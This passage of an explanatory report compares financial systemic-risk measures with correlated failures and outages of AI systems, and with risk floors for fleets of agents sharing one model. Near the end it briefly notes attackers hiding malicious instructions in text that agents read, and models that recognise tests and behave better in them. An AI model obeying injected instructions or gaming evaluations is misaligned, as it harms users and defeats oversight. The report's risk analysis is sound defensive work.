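The measures have another problem that better data would not solve. Löffler and Raupach (2015), in *Pitfalls in the use of systemic risk measures*, ignored estimation error and worked out how each measure responds when a bank changes its behaviour. Their model has 50 banks, each exposed to a common factor and to its own risks.

Suppose a bank takes on more private risk, for instance by betting on a single company. Its losses become more volatile, and the system becomes slightly riskier because the bank is part of it. But the bank's losses also become less correlated with the system's, so its ΔCoVaR falls. In one example, a bank that raised its private volatility from 15% to 25% a year cut its ΔCoVaR by 30%. If supervisors charged banks according to ΔCoVaR, they would charge this bank less even though it had become riskier.

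The perverse incentive applies to a typical bank with less than 10% of the system unless the bank's private risk is more than about 2.8 times its exposure to the common factor. MES and exposure ΔCoVaR do not create this incentive in the same model, but they share another fault with ΔCoVaR. If a dominant bank increases its exposure to the common factor, its competitors' measured risk can rise by a larger proportion than the dominant bank's.

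Löffler and Raupach also modelled contagion. ΔCoVaR tended to give a low score to the bank that spread the losses, while some other measures did the opposite. This is a serious weakness because people use ΔCoVaR to find the source of trouble.

Adrian and Brunnermeier would probably accept much of this. They write that ΔCoVaR should not be an explicit target for regulators or the basis for a tax on systemic risk. The objection therefore applies to that kind of use, but not to using ΔCoVaR for monitoring.

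### The reply from the measures' inventors

Acharya and Brunnermeier, two of the economists behind these measures, tested them with Pierret in *Systemic Risk Measures* (2025). They calculated ΔCoVaR, exposure ΔCoVaR, MES and SRISK for American financial firms from 1895 to 2023, and checked whether scores from before each period of financial stress predicted what happened to the firms during it.

The measures predicted which firms would have lower returns and more volatile shares. They also helped predict which banks would fail, lend less, earn less or lose uninsured deposits. They worked best in severe crises. Accounting figures often predicted well too, especially over longer periods, but combining them with the market measures worked better than using either alone.

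This answers the criticism that the rankings contain no information. It does not show that they can warn of a crisis, and Acharya and colleagues say they did not design the measures to do so. It also does not address the incentive problem. For most of that century the scores did not exist, so banks had no reason to manipulate them.

### Why the Basel Committee counts size and connections instead

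The Basel Committee does not use any of these measures to decide which banks are systemically important. Its method scores large banks in five categories with equal weight:

- size
- connections to other financial institutions
- how hard it would be to replace the bank's services
- complexity
- activity across borders

In each category, a bank's score is roughly its share of the total for a sample of the world's largest banks. A bank with shares of 6%, 5%, 4%, 3% and 2% would score 4% overall. Banks that score above a threshold must hold extra capital, and the amount rises with the score.

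The committee made this choice partly because it wanted to measure the damage that a bank's failure would cause rather than how likely the bank is to fail, and share prices reflect both. It also judged that several indicators together cover more aspects of the problem, and are simpler and more robust than models that rely on market data. Adrian and Brunnermeier add that any measure of extreme losses depends on a handful of observations and can jump after one bad week, while a bank's size is easy to measure at any time. Their forecasts therefore use size, debt and short-term borrowing.

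Indicators have their own faults. *Pitfalls in Systemic-Risk Scoring* examined regulatory data on 119 banks and found that the scoring method severely distorts how much extra capital each bank must hold. Part of a bank's score depends on things the bank doesn't control, such as exchange rates. The categories and weights are judgements that no observed crisis has confirmed.

*Where the Risks Lie* (Benoit, Colliard and colleagues, 2015) broadly divides the field's methods into two groups. One studies particular sources of risk with confidential data and leads to targeted but complicated rules. The other uses public market prices to produce a single number with no clear theory behind it. Neither group has replaced the other, and the Federal Reserve has monitored the market measures while applying indicator-based rules.

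### Counting failures instead of losses

The definition of CoVaR works for right-or-wrong test results if one counts failures, although such results give no continuous loss for a quantile regression. For the ten systems from worlds A and B, a system is in distress when it fails and in its ordinary state when it works, and the loss to the rest of the group is the number of failures among the other nine. CoVaR at the 95% level is the smallest number n for which, given the system's state, the probability that n or fewer of the other nine fail is at least 95%.

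In world A, the common shock causes 20% of any one system's failures (0.01 / 0.05). So when one system fails, all nine others fail at least 20% of the time, and the 95% level is 9. When the system works, there was no shock, and each of the others fails independently 4.04% of the time. At most one of them fails in 95.1% of such cases, so the 95% level is 1.

In world B, each condition has its own difficulty, which follows a beta distribution with parameters 4/19 and 4. If the system fails, that is evidence that the condition is hard, and the parameters become 23/19 and 4. Five or fewer of the others then fail 93.6% of the time and six or fewer 97.2%, so the 95% level is 6. If the system works, the parameters become 4/19 and 5. One or fewer of the others then fail 91.2% of the time and two or fewer 95.9%, so the 95% level is 2.

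| Failures among the other nine systems | World A (rare common shock) | World B (varying difficulty) |
|---|---|---|
| Average, if one system fails | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Average, if it works | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 95% level, if one system fails (CoVaR) | 9 | 6 |
| 95% level, if it works | 1 | 2 |
| **ΔCoVaR** | **8** | **4** |

The averages are identical because they depend only on how often pairs of systems fail together, which is the same in both worlds. ΔCoVaR is twice as high in world A because it depends on the whole distribution of joint failures. The formula z · ρ · σₛ misses this difference because it assumes a normal distribution.

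Because counts are whole numbers, a small change in the failure rate can make ΔCoVaR jump. In world A, the 95.1% is barely above the threshold, so a slightly higher failure rate would raise the ordinary level from 1 to 2 and lower ΔCoVaR to 7.

A rarer shock can also have no effect on ΔCoVaR. Suppose the shock occurs in 0.2% of conditions and each system still fails 5% of the time overall. The shock then accounts for only 4% of any one system's failures, so it falls beyond the 95% level. CoVaR is 2 whether that system fails or works, so ΔCoVaR is zero, as it would be if the systems failed independently. Yet all ten fail together on one input in 500, which would be intolerable for many uses. Value-at-risk has the same problem. Adrian and Brunnermeier define a version of CoVaR that uses expected shortfall, which would take account of the cases beyond the cut-off.

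Marginal expected shortfall can also be applied to AI systems, where it is the share of the group's worst 5% of conditions in which a given system fails. Since the ten systems are alike, each one's score is a tenth of the group's expected shortfall, or 37% in world A and 44% in world B. This measure ranks world B as riskier, as expected shortfall at the 95% level did.

### A ranking, and little else

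Estimating CoVaR by counting failures requires a table that shows which systems failed on which inputs. The same table gives the all-fail rate directly, without a conditional quantile. The all-fail rate is one system's error rate multiplied by the chance that all the others fail when it does. That is 5% × 20% = 1% in world A, and 5% × 0.2% = 0.01% in world B.

CoVaR also uses the data less efficiently. On a test of 1,000 inputs, a system with a 5% error rate fails about 50 times, and its CoVaR at the 95% level depends on the worst two or three of those cases. Stanford AIMS Lab's table of language-model answers is large enough for a rough estimate, but many tests are too small.

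ΔCoVaR adds a score for each member. Suppose the common shock in world A affected only eight of the ten systems, and the other two failed independently 5% of the time. ΔCoVaR would be 5 for each of the eight and zero for each of the other two, so a company choosing a backup would know to consider those two. Pairwise correlations would also reveal this simple pattern. ΔCoVaR is more useful when correlations are similar but only some of the systems are liable to total failure.

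Even this ranking can mislead about causes. For example, nine products might depend on one model that fails 1% of the time, and all nine fail when it does. Each product also fails on its own 4% of the time when the model works. If a product fails, there is a 20% chance that the model caused it, in which case everything else has failed too. The 95% level for the number of other systems that fail is therefore 9 if either the model or a given product fails, and 1 if that system works. ΔCoVaR is 8 for every product and for the model, even though only the model causes the others to fail.

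The average number of other failures does separate the model from a product. It is 8.64 higher when the model fails than when it works, but only 1.75 higher when a product fails. The average does not distinguish world A from world B, though, so an analyst who wants to make both distinctions needs the full distribution of failures.

### What a bank has and an AI system lacks

The most important difference is that listed banks have share prices. Each bank has a new price every trading day, and prices move even in years when no bank fails, because investors keep revising their view of what could go wrong. An analyst can therefore observe thousands of days on which banks moved closer to trouble or further from it. When an AI system gives a correct answer, there is usually no comparable sign of how close it came to a wrong one. The probability that a model assigns to its answer might sometimes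 be such a sign, but different models' probabilities are not on a common scale. The developer's share price is no substitute, since it reflects the whole business.

| What the bank measures use | The nearest equivalent for AI systems |
|---|---|
| A share price every day | None; for online services, a record of outages over time |
| Losses of any size, in money | Usually a right or wrong answer, with no severity |
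| Debts and equity (for SRISK) | None, because a model has no capital to absorb its errors |
| Decades of data on the same firms | Months, because developers keep replacing their models |
| Regular reports to a supervisor | Patchy disclosure, much of it voluntary |

The short life of AI models is almost as big a problem as their lack of a market price. Adrian and Brunnermeier required at least 260 weeks (five years) of returns for each firm. Few AI models stay in use that long without changes, and an estimate from an old version may not apply to the new one.

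Counting joint failures is practical for AI systems but hardly possible for large banks, whose history happens only once. A tester can run ten models on the same questions as often as necessary and choose questions likely to make them fail.

The Basel method may be easier to apply to AI than any of the market measures because it needs neither prices nor a history of failures. A regulator could count the organisations that depend on a model and the other systems that pass work to it, and estimate how long its users would need to switch. These figures would show how much damage the model's failure could do, but not how likely it is to fail at the same time as its alternatives. Estimating that likelihood requires a test of all of them on the same inputs, or a record of their failures over the same period.

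## Outages at several AI providers at once

Of all AI failures, outages produce the data most like a bank's daily share prices. Providers publish when each outage starts and ends, so an analyst can calculate how many minutes a service was down in every hour and compare services over the same period. A company that keeps a second provider as a backup needs to know how often both are down at once. Nobody seems to have published that figure for the main AI providers, although the data to calculate it are public.

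### Three outages on one morning

On 3 September 2026 Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all went down within 80 minutes of each other. Outages are common, but it is unusual for all three to go down at once, as Walker noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026). The times below are Pacific and come from the companies' status reports, as reported in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*.

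| Service | Start | End | Cause given by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 6:23 | 9:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 6:30 | 10:05 | An outage at its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | 7:43 | Fix at 8:17, marked resolved at 9:15 | A routing error |

Claude and Grok were down together for 2 hours 46 minutes. Claude, Grok and OpenAI were all down together for 34 minutes if OpenAI's outage ended with the fix, or 92 minutes if it ended when OpenAI marked it resolved. Google's Gemini may also have had an outage. Outside monitoring picked up a short rise in failures (Tauschek, 2026, *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*), but Google posted no incident.

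Nobody has shown that the outages had a common cause. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare, which many websites depend on, reported no major incident that morning. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", so other companies were using the Memphis centre. However, no company has linked the incidents, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*.

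Tauschek also suggests that users and automatic retries may have moved from the failed services to the others and overloaded them, which would be contagion rather than a common shock. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes how retries can cause similar failures. After a brief error at one provider, 100 test agents all retried at the same fixed intervals. Each burst used up the provider's rate limit, and a quarter of the requests failed permanently. But OpenAI blamed a routing error, not overload, so there is little evidence of such contagion on 3 September.

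One triple outage of 34 to 92 minutes is about what chance alone would produce in 22 months. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI and infrastructure providers between January 2025 and October 2026. In that registry, incidents lasting between one hour and a day disrupted developers for 887 hours at OpenAI, 838 at Anthropic and 234 at xAI (now SpaceXAI), or 5.5%, 5.2% and 1.5% of the roughly 16,000 hours covered. If the three failed independently, all three would be down together for about 0.055 × 0.052 × 0.015 × 16,000 = 0.7 hours, or 42 minutes.

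A second triple outage may have occurred on 2 June 2026. PulseAugur's *AI outages highlight need for multi-provider gateway architecture* (2026), an automatic summary of a developer's blog post, mentions overlapping outages at the same three providers that day. Two triple outages would be more than expected by chance, but not by enough to rule chance out.

### When the supplier is known

Two cloud failures in October 2025 spread to AI platforms, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026). On 20 October, a fault in the system that directs traffic to one of AWS's databases led to more than 315,000 problem reports in the United States. On 29 October, a fault in Azure's Front Door service, which routes web traffic, led to nearly 96,000. These counts come from Downdetector, a site where users report problems, and don't show how many AI services stopped, because the two clouds have many other customers.

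In Wu's registry, 27% of the AI disruptions with a stated cause came from a cloud supplier, 19% from too much demand and 14% from network routing. These shares may not hold for outages in general, since 95% of status reports give no cause. Providers may also be more willing to explain outages that were someone else's fault. A cloud failure causes a joint outage only if more than one AI provider depends on that cloud.

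### What the status pages show

The closest thing to a published joint outage figure is in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025), which counts the days on which both services in each pair had an outage. It covers eight services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI, using outage records up to August 2024. The last column below multiplies one service's outage days by the share of days on which the other had an outage.

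| Pair of services | Days with outages at both | Days expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Claude | 7 | 3.2 |
| ChatGPT and Anthropic's API | 5 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI's API and Claude | 3 | 2.1 |
| OpenAI's API and Anthropic's API | 1 | 1.8 |
| Claude and Character.AI | 0 | 2.0 |

(An API is the connection through which other companies' software uses a model.)

Chu and colleagues concluded that outages at different providers were not correlated, so customers could use one provider as a backup for another. That seems too strong for ChatGPT and Claude, which had outages on the same day about twice as often as expected. Chance would produce seven or more of these joint outage days only about 4% of the time. But OpenAI and Anthropic both had more incidents on weekdays and during American working hours, which raises the number of joint outage days without any shared fault, just as varying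 difficulty did in Eckhardt and Lee's model of software. If every outage fell on a weekday, the expected number for this pair would rise from 3.2 to 4.5. Character.AI and Anthropic both used Google's cloud but had no joint outage days.

Two outages on the same day may be hours apart. The typical incident lasted about an hour, so counts of same-day outages overstate how often a backup would have failed when a customer needed it.

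Services from one provider are poor backups for each other. When one of Anthropic's three services had an outage, each of the others had one on the same day more than 80% of the time, and 72% of Anthropic's incidents hit all three. At OpenAI, 8% of incidents hit all four services. Notebookcheck (2026) recommends a model that runs on the user's own hardware as a fallback because it keeps working when the provider is unreachable, though it is less capable than the large cloud models.

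Newer data are richer but include no figure for simultaneous outages. By Wu's totals, OpenAI and Anthropic would have been down together for about 46 hours in 22 months if they failed independently. The registry is public, so anyone could compare this with the actual overlap. Wu reports that 108 of the two companies' 156 outages did not overlap with any disruption at another provider or in infrastructure. The other 48 (31%) did, but that share is not a joint-failure rate, because the registry also contains 2,710 infrastructure incidents and many of the overlaps are probably coincidences.

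Downdetector's figures similarly don't show how often AI services failed together. Ookla, which runs the site, counted the days on which a service had more than ten times its usual number of problem reports. The total for four AI services rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, including 39 for Claude and 7 for Gemini. A day is counted once for each service affected, so the total includes shared days more than once. About three of Gemini's seven days would be expected to coincide with Claude's by chance alone. Some of the rise also reflects growth, since a service with many new users gets more reports for the same fault.

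### From downtime to conditional measures

Suppose two services, A and B, are each down 1% of the time, or 88 hours a year. If they fail independently, both are down at once for about 0.9 hours a year. If a fifth of each service's downtime is shared, both are down at once for about 18 hours a year, of which 17.5 come from shared outages and about half an hour from chance.

An analyst can calculate CoVaR here the same way as for the ten AI systems earlier, by comparing the hours when A is down with the hours when it is up. In the table, ΔCoVaR is the difference in the 95% level of B's downtime between these two groups of hours.

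| | Independent | 3% of outages shared | 20% of outages shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours a year when both are down | 0.9 | 3.5 | 18 |
| Chance that B is down when A is down | 1% | 4% | 21% |
| ΔCoVaR at the 95% level, in minutes per hour | 0 | 0 | 60 |

As with the ten systems, ΔCoVaR stays at zero while shared failures are rare. Here it jumps to a full hour once the shared part passes about 4%. The conditional probability in the second row changes smoothly and is easier to explain to a company choosing a backup.

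Neither measure accounts for the losses an outage causes. Wu studied developers who write automated trading programs for the Ethereum blockchain. During OpenAI outages, they released about a third fewer new programs, while programs already running traded as usual. The drop suggests that many developers did not switch quickly to another provider, although the blockchain doesn't record which AI service they used.

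### Why the estimates are rough

A three-hour outage is one event, so 88 hours of downtime a year is about 30 outages of that length. If a fifth of them are joint, the year's record shows six joint outages, and the 95% confidence interval for the underlying yearly rate runs from about 2 to 13. More years of data would help less than they would for banks, because providers change their suppliers. Chu and colleagues thought that the separation between OpenAI and Anthropic might come from their use of different clouds, Azure and Google, which would explain it only as long as that arrangement lasts.

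The definition of an outage matters even more. Chu and colleagues, like OpenAI, count a minute of partial outage as 0.3 of a full one. By that measure ChatGPT was down 0.34% of the time and Claude 0.16%. Wu's figures are above 5% for both companies, partly because they cover a later period and count every disruption in full. Expected joint downtime is the product of two such rates, so a definition that raises each rate tenfold raises expected joint downtime a hundredfold. An individual customer's downtime may also differ, because OpenAI averages its availability figures over all subscription tiers, models and types of error.

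### Failures that no status page records

A service can also respond on time with a wrong answer. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, describes, for example, a bank's credit model whose applicants gradually change as the bank enters a new market. The model's decisions get steadily worse, but it still scores every application on schedule, so a monitor that checks only whether the service is running reports no problem. The same can happen when a provider changes the model behind a service. Every customer then gets the new behaviour at once, so the change is a common shock without an outage.

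Switching between providers can introduce silent failures. Many companies switch through a gateway, a program that passes requests to several providers. Pandey and Singh found that when their gateway handled two requests from one conversation at the same time, one could overwrite the other's record, so the model answered without part of the conversation. Every request still returned a success code, and they noticed the fault only because they were testing whether the model stayed consistent over long conversations. A fault in a shared gateway can corrupt the answers from every provider a company reaches through it.

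Different hosts may also run the same model. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found 23 companies selling access to the same DeepSeek model in late 2025. Switching hosts helps with an outage but does not fix the model's own mistakes. Hosts can also differ in ways a status page would not show, such as returning the wrong error code or an empty error message. Measuring joint silent failures would require sending the same questions, with known answers, to several services every hour and recording which services get them wrong.

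### What financial supervisors want to know

Supervisors have mostly treated the problem as dependence on a few suppliers. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said the concentration of AI models and computing in a few outside firms was a possible source of systemic risk. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation between countries, reached similar conclusions, according to Shelby. In a 2024 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, about three quarters of British financial firms were already using AI.

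In December 2025, the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee published *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), which ranks by importance eleven features of AI that could make a financial crisis more likely or worse. The difficulty of monitoring AI systems comes first, the small number of providers second, and the widespread use of similar models third. Its proposals include new capital and liquidity requirements, labels on financial products that use AI, and more staff and computing for supervisors. It also notes that the main AI developers are outside financial supervisors' authority and that the extent of AI use in finance needs further study.

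British rules already require financial firms to collect some of the relevant data. Each firm must identify its important services, list the resources that each one depends on and set the longest disruption it could tolerate. The Treasury can also designate a supplier as critical to the financial system, which brings it under the regulators' rules, and Shelby reports that commentators expect large AI and cloud companies to be among those designated. By combining the firms' lists, a supervisor could see how many banks would lose a service if one provider failed, but not how often two providers fail together. To measure that, supervisors would need the start and end times of each provider's outages, with outages defined the same way for every provider.

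Limits on the length of a disruption also don't cover a credit model that keeps running but becomes less accurate. Shelby proposes that firms decide in advance how inaccurate a model may become before they treat the service as failed, and that they monitor its answers as well as whether it is running.

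## Expected shortfall for many agents running on one model

A bank can use a list of its suppliers to see which services it would lose if a model provider went down, but not to estimate the harm if the model kept running and went wrong in every product at once. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) is the fullest attempt so far to estimate that harm with systemic-risk measures. Nagaraj and Lee, Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, study "fleets" of AI agents that take actions such as moving money or changing code and all run on the same underlying model. Their preliminary monograph consists of mathematics and simulations and uses no data from real agents. Its central result is that the expected shortfall per agent never falls below a floor, however many agents there are.

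### A shared shock plus private harm

In the basic model, the harm that agent k does in one period is

Lₖ = aₖ · J + ξₖ

J is a shock that all the agents share, such as a bad model update or a malicious prompt that works on every copy. It equals M with probability p and zero otherwise. Agent k's exposure to the shock is aₖ, which averages 1 across the fleet. The last term, ξₖ, is agent k's private harm, which is independent across agents and has mean μ.

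The floor follows in four steps:

- In a very large fleet, the private harms average out to μ. The average harm per agent is therefore M + μ if the shock occurs and μ if it doesn't.
- The expected loss per agent is p · M + μ.
- If p is below 1 − τ, where τ is the level of the expected shortfall, every shock falls within the tail, and ordinary cases make up the rest of it.
- The expected shortfall per agent is therefore p · M / (1 − τ) + μ.

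Suppose the shock has a probability of 1% and does harm of 100, the mean private harm is 1, and expected shortfall is measured at the 95% level. The expected loss is 2. Of the worst five cases in every hundred, one has a harm of 101 and four have a harm of 1, so the expected shortfall is 105 / 5 = 21.

The table shows how quickly a fleet approaches this floor if private harm is exponentially distributed, as in one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations.

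| Number of agents | Expected shortfall per agent, no shared shock | Expected shortfall per agent, with the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 23.6 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 21.6 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 21.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 21.1 |
| Limit | 1 | 21 |

Pooling agents removes nearly all the risk above the average loss when there is no shock, but almost none when there is. With the shock, a fleet of 1,000 agents has an expected loss of 2,000 and an expected shortfall of about 21,000, or 2 and about 21 per agent.

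Expected shortfall can reflect a joint failure that affects only part of a group, which the all-fail rate does not count. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, 18 of 48 programs had the geometry mistake. If a shock of 100 hit that share of agents, the floor would be 100 × 0.375 × 0.01 / 0.05 + 1 = 8.5.

Nagaraj and Lee checked the formula by simulating fleets of up to 2,048 agents over 400,000 periods. With a shock of 1, a probability of 3% and a mean private harm of 0.15, the formula gives 0.750 and the simulation gave 0.752. The simulation draws its data from the same model as the formula, so the match confirms the algebra but not that real agents behave this way. Nagaraj and Lee chose plausible values for all the parameters in the monograph for illustration and did not estimate them.

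Another simulation modeled a more detailed fleet of customer-service agents that handle payments. A single agent would need $2,245 of protection to cover its recoverable losses at the 99% level. Each agent would need $153 in a fleet of 256 independent agents, and $782 in a fleet of 256 agents running on one model. These dollar amounts are also illustrative, but they show that sharing a model can cancel much, but not all, of the benefit of pooling.

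### The limit behind bank capital rules

The floor follows the same reasoning as the limit for a large pool of loans in Vasicek's *Loan portfolio value* (2002). The Basel Committee used that limit in its capital formula for banks that estimate their own borrowers' default probabilities. The formula gives the share of loans that would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. For loans with a 2% default probability and a correlation of 0.3, that share is 33%. Banks cover the expected 2% through interest and provisions, and they hold capital against the other 31 percentage points, less what they would recover from the borrowers.

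In 2003 the economist Michael Gordy showed that such a formula can work one loan at a time if there is only one shared factor and no loan is a large part of the pool. The capital a loan needs then does not depend on what else the bank holds.

Nagaraj and Lee replace Vasicek's shared factor, the state of the economy, which is normally distributed and can be slightly or very bad, with a shock that either happens or doesn't. They also replace the credit formula's value-at-risk with expected shortfall. In the example, value-at-risk would be 1 at the 95% level and 101 at the 99.9% level.

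Gordy's single-factor condition fails if a company uses several models. Suppose it splits its agents equally between two models, each with its own independent 1% shock. Each shock does half as much harm to the fleet, but shocks happen about twice as often. The expected loss is still 2, and the expected shortfall at 95% is still exactly 21. The shortfall stays at 21 with up to five models, because all the shocks fall within the worst 5% of cases, and drops to about 18 with six.

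Using two models helps because it lowers the chance that a shock hits the whole fleet from 1% to 0.01%. Expected shortfall at the 99% level reflects some of this improvement, falling from 101 to 51.5. Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting dependence on any single model, but a company that did so could see no change in its measured risk at the 95% level, which they use in most of their fleet simulations.

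### Two gauges and the gap between them

Nagaraj and Lee doubt that anyone can predict which agent will fail. They propose measuring how exposed a fleet of agents would be in bad conditions, an approach similar in spirit to CoVaR. They would use two measures to check each other, much as bank supervisors pair their stress tests.

The bottom-up gauge starts from each agent's permissions and controls. For each type of harm that can be reversed, it is

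mismatch = (exposure weight × reach) − (containment weight × containment)

An agent's reach is the harm it could do if it used all its permissions, and its containment is the harm its controls could prevent or reverse in time. The mismatch is weighted reach minus weighted containment, with weights that depend on conditions. In one illustration, an agent has a reach of 1 and a containment of 1.5. In normal conditions the weights are 0.3 on reach and 1 on containment, so the mismatch is 0.3 − 1.5 = −1.2 and the controls are more than enough. In an attack, the agent uses permissions it rarely uses otherwise, and its human reviewers fall behind. The weights become 2.2 and 0.4, and the mismatch rises to 2.2 − 0.6 = 1.6, even though the agent and its controls have not changed.

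The gauge adds up the mismatches of all the agents and takes the expected shortfall over possible conditions. It does this separately for each type of harm, because there is no accepted rate for converting leaked records into dollars. The idea comes from an index that compares the cash a bank could raise in a crisis with the money its creditors could withdraw.

The top-down gauge ignores the details of each agent. It is a regression that projects the fleet's extreme losses from a few things a company can observe:

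- how common attacks are
- how concentrated the fleet is on one model
- how many steps agents take between human checks
- how much the agents can reach
- how long ago someone last validated the model
- how much of the fleet's activity its controls cover
- how freely agents can send each other instructions

Nagaraj and Lee prove that the best top-down projection matches the bottom-up gauge exactly only if these observable drivers contain everything that determines the bottom-up risk. Otherwise, the unexplained variation measures the effect of what the drivers omit. In their simulation, the drivers explained 95% of the variation in risk with no hidden factor and 53% with one.

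The proof treats the bottom-up figure as the true risk. In practice, someone has to guess the weights, so a gap between the two gauges may only mean that a weight is wrong. The gauges can also agree while both miss a risk, for example if all the agents send their requests through a gateway that is in neither the inventory of permissions nor the list of drivers.

Even when the gap is real, fleet-wide totals don't show its cause. Nagaraj and Lee concede that a hidden shared factor, contagion and agents copying one another all look alike in those totals. They suggest changing which agents can message which others and observing the effect. Knight and Leveson similarly learned the causes of joint failures by correcting faults and rerunning the programs. Nobody has yet fitted the top-down measure to a real fleet, because that would require a record of incidents across many fleets.

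### Harm that cannot be undone

The mismatch formula does not apply to irreversible harm, such as deleting a database that has no backup, since nothing can offset the damage afterwards. For this case Nagaraj and Lee derive a separate floor:

F = θ · φ₀ + θ · g · (φ − φ₀) · (1 − c) · p / (1 − τ)

Here θ is the size of the harm, φ₀ is the chance that an agent causes it in ordinary conditions, and φ is the chance that an exposed agent causes it during a shock. The share of agents exposed to the shock is g. The strength of prevention is c, between 0 and 1, where 1 means that an agent can do nothing more harmful in a shock than at other times.

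With θ = 1, φ₀ = 1%, φ = 50%, p = 3%, every agent exposed and no prevention, the floor on expected shortfall at the 95% level is 0.304. A simulation with 4,096 agents gave 0.307. Either exposing only half the agents or adding prevention of strength one half lowers the floor to 0.157. The formula does not include the number of agents or any control that works after the fact.

A similar calculation can show, before anyone builds an agent, that monitoring will not be enough. If an agent wrongly makes an irrevocable payment of at least $50,000 in 0.59% of sessions, the expected shortfall at 99% is at least $50,000 × 0.0059 / 0.01, or about $30,000. A company with a limit of $2,500 would have to remove the agent's power to make such payments, because better monitoring could not bring the shortfall under the limit.

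These results depend heavily on what counts as monitoring. Nagaraj and Lee assume that monitoring acts only after the harm is done, and they concede that the conclusion weakens if reviewers can stop some harmful actions. In their medical example, requiring a person to approve a recommendation before anyone acts on it counts as prevention. The theorem is therefore close to being true by definition, but it gives designers a practical test, which is whether a control acts before or after the irreversible step.

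Another of their simulations shows why a good reviewer may not be enough. Reviewers blocked 90% of the harmful actions they checked but could not check everything. Irreversible payments still got through in about 6.6 of every 10,000 sessions, which would be 660 sessions a year for a service that runs a million a year.

### Agents on different models that copy each other

Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents can still share some risk when each runs on a different model, if they respond to one another. Suppose that each agent follows the others' lead and adds to its own harm a fraction λ of their average harm. This extra harm feeds back to the other agents, so the fleet's average harm is multiplied by 1 / (1 − λ). With λ = 0.5, the expected loss in the example doubles from 2 to 4 and the floor from 21 to 42.

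If the degree to which agents defer to each other, λ, is constant, it only magnifies existing shocks. Without a shared shock, a large fleet's average harm is higher but does not vary, so its expected shortfall equals its expected loss. Expected shortfall exceeds expected loss if agents defer to each other more under stress, for instance when they have little time or weak evidence of their own. In one simulation, the agents shared no model, prompt or tool, and each had a mean private harm of 0.15. λ was 0.1 in normal periods and 0.6 in the 3% of periods that were stressful. In a large fleet, the average harm is 0.15 / (1 − 0.1) = 0.167 in normal periods and 0.15 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.375 in stressful ones. The expected shortfall at 95% is 0.292, compared with an expected loss of 0.173.

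Stress still reaches all of these agents at the same moment. The theorem shows that a common environment can cause joint failure even without a common model. Dividing the fleet into groups helps only if the groups face stress at different times, and a market panic would reach them all at once. Even with 64 fully independent groups, about a tenth of the extra risk remained.

The effect is also small compared with that of a large shared shock. In the first example, the mean private harm is 1 and the chance of stress is 1%. With those figures, a rise in deference from 0.1 to 0.6 gives an expected shortfall of about 1.4, compared with 21 for the shared shock. Agents under stress would have to pass on 99% of the harm they see in others to reach 21 through deference alone.

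It is unknown whether real agents behave this way. Nagaraj and Lee cite a 2025 herding experiment by Hansen and Lee, in which language models without special instructions followed the crowd less often than finance professionals had. Nagaraj and Lee say no experiment has tested whether stress makes agents more deferential. They propose repeating the herding test with tighter deadlines or conflicting evidence, which would be cheap and settle whether the theorem matters in practice.

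### Why AI has no equivalent of bank capital

A bank supervisor can turn a number like 21 into a requirement to hold that much capital. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents have no equivalent to capital, because capital works only if three conditions hold.

Expected shortfall requires losses to be measured in a common unit. An agent may expose customers' data, send money to the wrong person and break a regulation in one session, and converting these harms to one unit requires a value judgement. The protection must also offset losses from any source, as a dollar of capital does. Staff who review payments cannot restore deleted files, and each extra reviewer helps less than the last. Finally, money must be able to repair the loss later, which it cannot do for leaked data.

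They propose finding the cheapest combination of controls that would keep every type of harm within the company's limits, instead of calculating a capital figure. In their simulation, adding more human review and more ability to reverse actions eventually brought the value-at-risk for financial harm below the $2,500 limit, but expected shortfall stayed above it because the rare irrevocable payments remained.

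The argument is strongest for harm that isn't financial. Its main example of irreversible harm, a large payment to the wrong account, is less convincing because the bank can repay the customer from its own funds even if it never recovers the money. Capital is meant to cover such losses, so a bank whose agents trade or make payments could reasonably hold capital against their joint failure. But holding capital would not protect patients if a hospital's agents gave thousands of them the same bad advice.

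### Attackers make past frequencies misleading

The shared factor in Vasicek's model is the economy, but Nagaraj and Lee expect extreme harm from AI agents to come mainly from people who study the defences against them and, for example, hide malicious instructions in text that an agent will read. Attackers can change methods when a defence improves, so the number of successful attacks last year is a poor guide to the number next year. Test results are a poor substitute for the missing history because a model may recognise a test and behave better in it than in real use.

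A shared model also becomes a more attractive target as more agents depend on it, because breaking it harms everyone who uses it rather than one company. Nagaraj and Lee compare the attacker's reward with the cost of the attack and the risk of being caught. With their illustrative figures, a criminal seeking profit would switch from attacking one company's own system to attacking the shared model once more than about 36 agents depended on it. An attacker who mainly wants to cause disruption would switch at five.

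If attackers try harder as the reward grows, the floor on expected shortfall rises with the number of agents. In one simulation, the probability of a successful attack was 0.05% times the number of agents, and expected shortfall at 95% rose from 0.16 with one agent to 1.15 with a hundred. A company that ran ten agents safely for a year and then expanded to a thousand would be relying on an attack probability that no longer applied.

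Published records of attacks are also biased toward small, separate incidents, because most attackers want money and choose easy targets. Someone willing to attack a shared model may leave no record before a serious attack, and collecting more incident data would not correct this.

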